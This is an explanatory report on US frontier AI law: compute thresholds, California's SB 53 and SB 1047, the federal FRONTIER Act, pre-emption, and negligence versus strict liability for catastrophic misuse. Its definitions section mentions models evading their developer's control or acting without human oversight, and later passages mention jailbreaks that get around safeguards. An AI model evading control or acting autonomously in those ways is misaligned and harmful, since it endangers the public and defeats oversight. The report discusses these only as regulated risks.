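# A duty of care for frontier AI developers and federal pre-emption of state AI laws

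## Frontier models, catastrophic misuse and who regulates them now

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2024, American legislators have argued over how far these companies should be legally responsible if somebody uses a model to kill large numbers of people or cause damage on a comparable scale. Several proposals rest on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. Some would also let a federal official suspend a model. A few states have already written their own rules, so legislators drafting a federal bill have to decide whether it should displace them, which is known as pre-emption.

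### What counts as a frontier model

Legislators who want to regulate the most dangerous models have to identify them before anyone has tested them, so they usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, designed to be general-purpose and usable for a wide range of tasks. The leading federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has the same threshold.

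The number is the total count of arithmetic operations in training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, describes the unit as operations per second, which would make it a speed. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,170 years to reach the total, and 100,000 such chips at full speed would need under twelve days. Both texts include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages.

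Compute is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. California's legislature acknowledged this in its findings, warning that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk. Under the federal bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. If better algorithms let developers reach today's capabilities with less compute, Congress would have to amend the act to cover models below the threshold.

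Accounts differ on how many models meet the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets it, but also that roughly five to eight companies fall under the law. It is just possible that both claims are true, since a frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. But published estimates of training compute put existing models above 10²⁶, so the count of companies is more believable than the claim that no model meets the threshold.

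California and the federal FRONTIER Act both place heavier duties on larger developers, but they define "large" differently. In California, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act also counts spending. Its threshold is more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over 36 months, with a "very large" tier at $5 billion and $10 billion. A young laboratory that has raised billions but sold little could therefore count as large under the federal definition but not under California's.

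### Misuse by a person and models acting alone

Catastrophic misuse occurs when a person uses a model to cause mass casualties or very large damage, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The statutory term, "catastrophic risk", is broader because it also covers harm that a model does without anyone directing it.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if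 a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

Help with a weapon is clearly misuse, unlike evasion of control. The clause on unsupervised conduct can cover both misuse and conduct that isn't misuse, since a criminal can start an autonomous agent, give it a target and leave it to run unsupervised.

Under that clause, a hacker who steers a model step by step through an attack seems to fall outside SB 53's definition, however large the damage, because the hacker supplies the human oversight. The FRONTIER Act closes much of this gap by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons. It also drops the words "expert-level" and covers any assistance that is not publicly available. Its definitions section explains neither "cyber weapon" nor "cyberattack", so a court or regulator would have to decide whether a working exploit for one program is enough.

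Both texts exclude risk from information that people could find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model. So the relevant measure is how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it. Researchers call this uplift.

The distinction between misuse and malfunction affects liability even where one definition covers both. In a case of misuse, another person commits the crime that harms the victims, and courts have often hesitated to hold one party responsible for what another chose to do. That reason for hesitation does not apply when a model acts on its own.

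### The evidence that misuse is foreseeable

A duty of care reaches only foreseeable harm, which gives legal weight to what developers know about their own models.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos. CSIS recounts that Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. On September 1 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical cybersecurity level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's scale for dangerous capabilities. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. OpenAI set out the classification in *Path to Astra* (2026) and planned to limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

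The evidence on chemical and biological weapons is more mixed. Anthropic wrote in its June 9, 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A randomized laboratory trial of mid-2025 models with 153 novices found no significant uplift.

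These results are compatible because the trial tested beginners, while Anthropic's statement concerned well-resourced attackers and a model about a year newer with its protections off. A null result from 153 people also does not rule out a modest effect. As of early October 2026, no comparable trial with that year's models was known, so it is still unclear what a novice can now do in a laboratory.

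Most of this evidence comes from the developers, and outsiders can only partly check it. This weakness matters less for foreseeability than it would elsewhere, because a company that has published a finding that its model can help attackers will struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen an attack. A company might therefore prefer not to investigate such risks. A duty of care partly addresses this problem, because the usual test includes what a reasonable developer would have found out.

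### Paying after harm and acting before it

A legislature can enforce a duty of care through private lawsuits, public penalties or both. In a private lawsuit, the plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness caused an injury. An attorney general seeking a penalty may need to prove only the carelessness, even if nobody was hurt. In either case the standard is reasonable care, meaning the precautions that a prudent company would take in the circumstances.

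Making companies pay for harm after it happens can also help prevent it, because a company that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to spend money on avoiding them. Legislators need not know which precautions are best for this to work. But compensation does little for people who have been killed, and a developer cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover. Beyond that limit, a worse catastrophe costs it nothing extra, so its incentive to prevent the worst cases is smaller than the harm would justify.

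According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use because of an "imminent catastrophic risk", subject to review by a federal court. Such a stop order is meant to prevent harm, so the official issuing it has to predict whether the model will cause any. Waiting for proof may mean acting too late, but acting early may deprive people of a harmless model they rely on.

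The state laws now on the books mostly require developers to disclose information. Brookings correctly distinguishes California's approach from both advance approval and liability after the event, but it somewhat overstates the effect of SB 53 in crediting it with creating "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". The phrase "due care" appears in the legislature's findings, while the operative sections require a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. A company that followed a weak framework could meet that requirement and still have been careless.

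Pre-emption determines whose rules apply, but does not directly protect anyone from a model. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, and Congress can use that power to set a floor, which leaves states free to be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. It can also add a savings clause listing the state laws that remain in force. A ceiling set by a demanding federal law could protect the public better than scattered state laws do, but one set by a weak federal law would replace state protections with little.

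### Who regulates in December 2026

No federal statute yet governs catastrophic risk from frontier models. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on December 2 that states were still moving ahead with regulation "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation".

Washington instead has a mixture of voluntary arrangements and older powers. In June the White House set up a framework under which companies can choose to give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has evaluation agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. June also brought one binding measure, an export control directive that blocked people without US citizenship from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CSIS dates the directive to June 12. In late September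 President Donald Trump announced that technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord to "self-police", according to Business Standard's *California governor Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would change this. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and, as of early September, no action since the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on July 23. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, a member of the next Congress will have to reintroduce it.

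Three states have enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the first, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it is not yet in force. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modeled on the other two laws.

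More state laws may follow, as Michigan and Massachusetts have bills at earlier stages. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's bill died in the state senate this year after a White House office called it "unfixable". Its Republican author plans to reintroduce it. In September, Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new safety plans, an order that LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as a revival of parts of the bill he had vetoed.

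Laws on frontier models are a small part of state AI law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many state measures concern children's chatbots, hiring or consumer protection. A federal pre-emption clause limited to catastrophic risk would leave most of these measures in force, but one covering "AI" in general might not.

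The Trump administration has consistently opposed state regulation of AI. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws failed in the Senate in 2025, and the main attempts to override those laws since then have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

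Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's lead Democrat, is already reworking the bill so that stricter state laws would survive it, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the changes. She may still need Republican votes, because under present Senate rules it takes 60 votes to end debate on most bills, four more than the Democrats have. Trump could also veto the bill, and with every member voting, an override would require 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

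## How negligence law applies when someone else misuses a model

Without a federal statute, people hurt in an attack that involved a frontier model would have to sue under tort law, which is mostly state law and lets injured people claim compensation from those who wronged them. Judges have made most of it case by case, and it applies to a new technology from the start. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that no American law exempts software from tort law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is much narrower than such an exemption, protecting website owners from liability for what their users post.

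Negligence is the main tort. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a RAND primer he wrote with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, covers developers whose models cause large-scale harm or help someone else cause it. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is of a kind for which courts award damages.

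In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model after cutting short its tests for biological misuse. A man with some laboratory training gets past the model's filters, grows a pathogen with the model's help, and spreads it at an airport. Two thousand people die. The attacker has no money, so the victims' families sue the developer.

### Whether the developer owes a duty

People and companies whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owe reasonable care to those at risk. That is the rule in the Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow. A company owes this duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably endanger, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. The duty does not depend on a contract, so the families can sue even if none of the dead had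 ever used the model.

The developer's best hope at this stage is a ruling that it owed no duty of care. Judges can decide on public policy grounds that a whole category of defendants owes no duty, which ends the case before a jury hears it. In 2023 California's supreme court did this for employers whose workers caught Covid on the job and infected their households, partly because of what such liability would do to the wider community. Courts have also held that car dealers have no duty to check whether a customer has a driver's license.

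Some people in the industry want similar protection for general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who argued in 2024 that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan disagrees, but he accepts that judges may have to narrow the duty for everyday misuse. Suppose a model teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. Few judges would hold the developer liable merely for releasing a model that is good at teaching coding.

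If a model helped someone carry out an attack with a weapon of mass killing, the victims' families could cite a fairly close precedent. In 2001 Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, died after someone mailed anthrax spores. His widow sued the federal government, alleging that the spores came from an Army laboratory. Florida's supreme court held in 2008 that whoever holds anthrax owes a duty to guard against a thief who might kill people with it. The ruling settled only the duty, so the widow still had to prove carelessness. It also concerned theft, so it fits a developer that lets hackers steal a model better than one that releases a model on purpose.

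The AI suits filed by January 2026 are further from the airport case. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a teenager's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and treated the chatbot as a product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling. A suit filed against OpenAI in December 2025 alleges that its chatbot encouraged a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. The mother, like the people at the airport, was not the model's user. But the complaint alleges that the model pushed her son toward the crime, whereas the airport attacker had already decided to attack.

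### Breach and the Learned Hand test

If the families establish that the developer owed them a duty, a jury decides whether it took reasonable care. California's standard jury instruction includes no formula for deciding this.

Lawyers and judges often reason more explicitly, with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor while its attendant was ashore. In Hand's test, a defendant is negligent for leaving out a precaution if the burden of the precaution, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

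B < P × L

Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, the relevant P is the amount by which the precaution would lower the probability.

Suppose that a safeguard costs $40 million a year and lowers the yearly probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. If the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the expected saving is $100,000 a year, and a developer that omits the safeguard has not been careless. If it would cost $1 trillion, the expected saving is $100 million a year, and reasonable care requires the safeguard. These numbers are invented, but a trillion-dollar loss is plausible. Federal agencies value a statistical life at more than $10 million in their cost-benefit analyses, so 100,000 deaths would amount to a loss of more than $1 trillion.

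Nobody can measure the 1 in 10,000 figure. With a $1 trillion loss, the safeguard breaks even when it lowers the yearly probability of catastrophe by 1 in 25,000. The families' expert might put the reduction at 1 in 5,000, which makes the safeguard worth $200 million a year, while the developer's expert might say 1 in 100,000, which makes it worth $10 million. No accident record exists that could show which of them is right, and a statistician would need roughly 30,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly probability was below 1 in 10,000.

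A developer can measure how often a filter blocks dangerous questions. To estimate the probability of an attack, it would also have to know how many people want to commit one, how many of them would use its model, and how many would fail without the model.

The burden of precautions is uncertain too, because it falls partly on people other than the developer. A filter strict enough to stop the attacker may also block virologists working on vaccines. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter rules mainly because it lets courts weigh benefits such as vaccine research, including those that nobody pays the developer for.

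The problem remains if a statute sets the standard. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have imposed a duty of reasonable care, and the FRONTIER Act has its own cost-benefit benchmark. With or without a statute, a judge or jury that cannot determine the probability of harm is likely to focus on which tests the developer ran, how it responded to the results, and what its competitors were doing.

### Why following the industry is not enough

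The developer may reply that no other company ran longer tests. Hand rejected that kind of defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The crews would have heard a storm warning if they had had working radio receivers, but few tug owners supplied them. Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

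It matters that industry custom is not a full defense, because this industry has only a handful of leading companies. If it were, five developers could all skip an expensive test, and each could defend itself by showing that the other four had skipped it too.

Industry custom still counts as evidence, most heavily against a company that falls below it. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as a strong sign of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. One company's caution can therefore raise the legal risk for its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI have both limited access to some of their most capable models, so a competitor that gave everyone an equivalent model without safeguards would need to justify that decision.

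Kevin Frazier, a law and AI researcher at the University of Texas, thinks it is too early to rely on tort law while the industry's norms are so new. Weil (2025) argues against this view in *The Case for AI Liability*. Frazier is right that developers can't know in advance exactly what a jury will demand, but Hand held tug owners liable for not having working radios even though their industry had no settled norm about them.

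### When a crime breaks the chain

Judges used to treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation between an earlier careless act and the harm. The modern trend, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, is to ask whether the crime was foreseeable. Misuse that the defendant could not have foreseen is an "intervening cause" and ends the defendant's liability. Under the Second Restatement, a crime does not excuse the defendant's conduct if the danger of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who gives a stranger the key to somebody's house can still be liable if the stranger burgles it.

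The families could cite developers' own reports to show that a biological attack was foreseeable. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to Ramakrishnan, it reported in June 2026 that one model had reached that threshold. Foreseeability does not require that a novice has already built a weapon, and neither report means that one has.

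A developer may not be liable even for misuse it could have foreseen. Courts have protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability undesirable or too hard to administer. Congress then barred most such suits in 2005. No federal law gives AI developers similar protection, but judges could reach a similar result on their own. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect the states to differ over AI misuse as they have over guns.

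The comparison with guns is weaker for a model that the developer runs on its own servers. A gun maker loses control of a gun when it sells it, but the developer of a hosted model can watch for suspicious requests, refuse them, and close the account at any point during the misuse. Released weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can download and run, are more like guns because the developer can't take them back, but this also makes the decision to release them more serious.

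### Proving that the model made the difference

The families must show that the attack would probably not have happened without the developer's carelessness. This is likely to be the hardest part of their case.

The developer's obvious answer is that the attacker could have used public information instead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that attackers like this one would succeed 10% of the time with textbooks and search engines and 15% of the time with the model. Of every 15 attacks that succeed with the model, 10 would have succeeded anyway. The chance that the model made the difference is one in three, so the families lose. If the model raised the success rate to 30%, the chance would be two in three. So under the ordinary standard of proof, a model has to more than double the attacker's chance of success before its developer owes anything. A smaller increase could still cause thousands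 of deaths across many possible attacks.

Even then, the families have shown only that the model made a difference to the attack. They must also show that the developer's breach caused the deaths, and in the airport case the breach was cutting its tests short. It didn't cause them if longer tests would have found nothing, or if the attacker would have switched to another company's model. The argument about switching becomes stronger as more models gain the same capabilities. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match the hacking ability of his company's newest model within a year and a half.

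Courts sometimes relax these rules when strict proof would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs, and Ramakrishnan collects examples. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor went overboard and was not missed until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain did not turn back, and the shipowner had to pay in full although nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor. Such rulings would help the families. But in both cases the victim was in the defendant's care, as a patient or a crew member, and was not killed by a third person. Judges may be less generous when a third person kills someone who was a stranger to the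 defendant.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, affect both breach and causation. Reasonable care doesn't require an unbreakable filter, so a successful jailbreak doesn't by itself prove negligence. It doesn't excuse the developer either, because everyone in the industry knows that people will attempt jailbreaks. In the Hand test, jailbreaks lower the value of a safeguard. If half of the attackers get around the $40 million safeguard, its expected savings fall from $100 million to $50 million, and it is still worth buying. If three-quarters do, the savings fall to $25 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. But a developer that wins on that point has argued that nothing affordable would have made the model safe, so the families can respond that it shouldn't have released the model at all.

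Proof is even harder when a developer releases a model's weights. A developer that runs its own model can keep logs, and a court can order it to hand them over. With downloaded weights, there may be no record that the attacker used the model, and he may have removed its safeguards by training it further. Ramakrishnan points out that this could perversely lead a developer worried only about lawsuits to prefer the riskier form of release, because it leaves less evidence. Under a negligence rule, the developer also has a reason not to release the weights, because a jury might find the release itself careless.

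The drug DES harmed the daughters of women who took it. California once let these daughters recover damages from manufacturers according to market share because they couldn't identify which company had made their mothers' pills. The pills were interchangeable, but AI models differ in what they can do and in how well their developers guard them, so the same solution would be difficult to justify.

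The families also start with much less information than the developer. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier companies' practices as "often highly opaque". Once a suit is under way, the families' lawyers can demand internal documents, but they need experts to interpret them. Many of the best-qualified experts have worked for the companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

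Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine, under which a jury could infer that the developer was careless from the model's behavior alone if, for example, the same behavior would be criminal in a person. This would help victims' families if the model had coached a user whose plan to poison someone was evident, but it would do little for them if the attacker had split his project into many innocent-looking questions.

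### What the victims could recover

Injured survivors and relatives of the dead can claim damages, but many others with losses can't. In negligence cases, courts generally refuse compensation for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the plaintiff's own body or property. California's supreme court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover the income they lost when residents moved out after the Aliso Canyon gas leak near Los Angeles. If the airport closed for a month, its shops probably couldn't recover their lost income either. A cyberattack that stopped payments across the country might do enormous damage but lead to few successful negligence claims.

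Judges may also limit liability because it is "enormous" or "indeterminate", as van der Merwe and colleagues warn. A judgment can take years or even decades, while developers replace their models every few months. Most viable claims settle before judgment, and settlements pay victims but do not clarify for other developers what the law requires.

The largest gap arises when the damage exceeds the developer's assets and insurance. The families of two thousand victims might receive partial payment, while those harmed by a trillion-dollar catastrophe would receive almost nothing. Insurers cap their coverage and may be unwilling to price a risk with no history and no clear upper limit. Liability policies also commonly exclude acts of war, which could rule out coverage if the attacker works for a foreign state. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues could not tell from public information whether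 frontier developers had such insurance.

A company facing ruin may even become more dangerous. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused a catastrophe and is awaiting judgment. Because it has little left to lose, it may rush out a riskier, more profitable model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would replace negligence with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In the example that opens Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, a neighbor whose pet tiger bites off your hand owes you compensation even if the cage was good. Weil thinks frontier AI development should also count as abnormally dangerous.

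Part of his case is that the families would no longer have to prove what a careful developer would have done. He also argues that negligence law doesn't cover failures that no known precaution could have prevented. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because releasing the model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had argued in its defense in court that its model's behavior was impossible to predict. Each one had said that it took reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument on this point, though a jury would still need some way to judge whether the risk of release was too high.

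Weil's second proposal deals with losses too large for any company to pay. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) identifies the limits on punitive damages (damages beyond compensation) as a major failing of current law. Weil proposes letting people sue over disasters that were nearly catastrophic and making the developer pay at that point for the larger risk it took, an idea he discusses in AXRP's *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

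Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that does $100 million in damage, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of contributing to one that does $10 trillion. The expected cost of the larger attack is $10 million, but no court will collect $10 trillion. If courts instead add $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller attack occurs, the developer's expected payment rises by $10 million, which equals the expected cost of the larger attack. This gives the developer a reason to reduce the risk of the larger attack.

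The scheme works only if a smaller disaster comes first and reveals something about the larger danger. A court would also have to estimate the 1 in 1,000,000 figure, which is even harder than estimating P in the Hand test. The award in this example is 100 times the compensation, but the US Supreme Court has said that few awards above single-digit multiples will satisfy the Constitution. And $10 billion would bankrupt many companies unless the law required them to carry insurance. Still, the scheme would make a developer pay for a catastrophe it narrowly avoided, which no ordinary damages rule does.

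For misuse, it is hard to decide how far strict liability should extend. If it covered every misuse, the developer would have to pay for the coding student's theft from the crypto wallet. Its defenders can limit it to abnormally dangerous capabilities, but then someone has to decide which capabilities count. A model that attacks a power grid by itself presumably would qualify. A model that finds flaws in complicated software is a harder case, because the grid's defenders need it as much as its attackers do. Ramakrishnan argues that the only sensible way to decide is to weigh risks against benefits, which courts already do in negligence cases. Existing doctrine is also against Weil here. Courts have generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on people who sell dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them, and under the Third Restatement an activity in common use can't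 count as abnormally dangerous.

Weil responds to the worry about lost benefits by arguing that governments should subsidize useful AI directly. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's calculation when a particular user asks for a particular piece of code. The developer would still bear the whole cost if the code did harm and receive little of the benefit if it did good, so it would have a reason to refuse. A subsidy precise enough to correct that would be very hard to design.

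He also argues that strict liability works worse than negligence when a catastrophe would bankrupt the company. One of his examples involves a developer with $5 billion in assets, a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion, and three safety programs. The table completes the arithmetic, and its last column adds the cost of each program to the company's expected payout under strict liability. The company can never pay out more than its $5 billion in assets.

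| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Company's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The public is much better off with the comprehensive program. But under strict liability, the company's cheapest choice is the basic one, because most of the harm falls on people it can't compensate. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care isn't liable, so if a court would accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the company can spend $50 million instead of $60 million.

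Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can do better, but his own numbers show that the prospect of damages won't always make a company take the precautions a court would require. If the court would accept nothing less than the comprehensive program, the company could spend $200 million on that program or buy the basic one, at a total expected cost of $60 million even if it always loses in court. If it considered only money, it would choose the basic program, though concern for its reputation or for human life might change that decision.

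Requiring the company to carry insurance would shift more of the loss back to it through premiums, if insurers were willing to sell enough coverage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 imposed a similar requirement on nuclear power. Ramakrishnan and his co-authors conclude in the 2024 article that tort law should supplement regulation and can't replace it. Participants in a RAND panel took a similarly mixed approach, listing courts as one of six tools (*Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*, RAND, 2025).

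Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures also consider making directors and officers personally liable when a developer wrongfully causes a catastrophe without having employed independent experts to look for the risk. Few directors could pay for even a small part of the damage, but they would have their own money at stake when deciding whether to hire outside evaluators. Hiring them costs far less than a catastrophe, and a court can easily check whether the developer did so.

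## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed it

Under ordinary negligence law, a developer finds out what reasonable care required only after a disaster and a court ruling. In 2024 California's legislature tried to write a duty of reasonable care into statute beforehand. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and let the state's attorney general sue them. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that cover much the same companies but rely on disclosure and, in Illinois, audits.

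### Which models and harms SB 1047 covered

State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled version, which both chambers passed and sent to the governor. Until 2027, the bill would have covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning such a model, which means adjusting its weights with further data, would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

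From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds by regulation, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. The main thresholds were 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or $1 for every 10¹⁸ operations. If cloud prices fell to half that rate, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, and the agency couldn't lower the cost threshold to cover it. As computing became cheaper, the bill would have covered fewer of the models at any given level of capability.

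The duties concerned "critical harm" that a model caused or "materially enabled". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. A catch-all clause covered other harms of comparable severity. The bill didn't define "mass casualties", while SB 53 uses a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured.

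Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would have covered an attack on critical infrastructure in which a hacker steered a model step by step, since it was enough under the bill for the model to provide precise instructions.

### Duties before training and before release

A developer would have had to meet most of the bill's requirements before it started training a model. It would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, stopping the training and every copy of the model the developer controlled. This duty would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would have had to describe the conditions in which it would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown.

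The main document the bill required was a written safety and security protocol. It had to specify protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care, set out a testing procedure, and explain how the tests accounted for people modifying the model later. Its requirements had to be objective enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them. The developer had to follow the protocol, review it every year, publish a redacted copy, and show the full text to the attorney general on request.

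Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make sure people could trace the model's actions back to it.

If there was still an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. This provision seems stricter than the ones around it because it doesn't mention care. A developer that tested thoroughly and still missed an unreasonable risk would apparently have broken it. A court might have interpreted it more leniently, and the word "unreasonable" leaves room to weigh a model's benefits. But developers would not have needed advance permission, so each would have made the first judgment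 about its own model.

From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual compliance statement. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. Incidents included the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on a model, and a model acting on its own, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

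### What the attorney general could have done

The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation, and up to 30% for a later one. For a model that cost $1 billion in compute, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or amounted to an imminent threat to public safety.

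The bill didn't attach that condition to injunctions, which are court orders to act or stop acting. The attorney general could therefore apparently have asked a judge to block a release before any harm occurred. To win, the state would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, using the same unmeasurable probabilities that make the Hand test hard to apply. A developer that failed to publish its protocol but harmed nobody could have faced an injunction, though not the percentage penalty.

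The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages. If a company had arranged its subsidiaries to escape liability, a court could have held the affiliated companies jointly liable. The bill would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its users.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists at least six amended versions, the last two dated August 19 and August 22, 2024. Anthropic (2024), in a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, described a version that required a developer's testing to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not cause a catastrophe.

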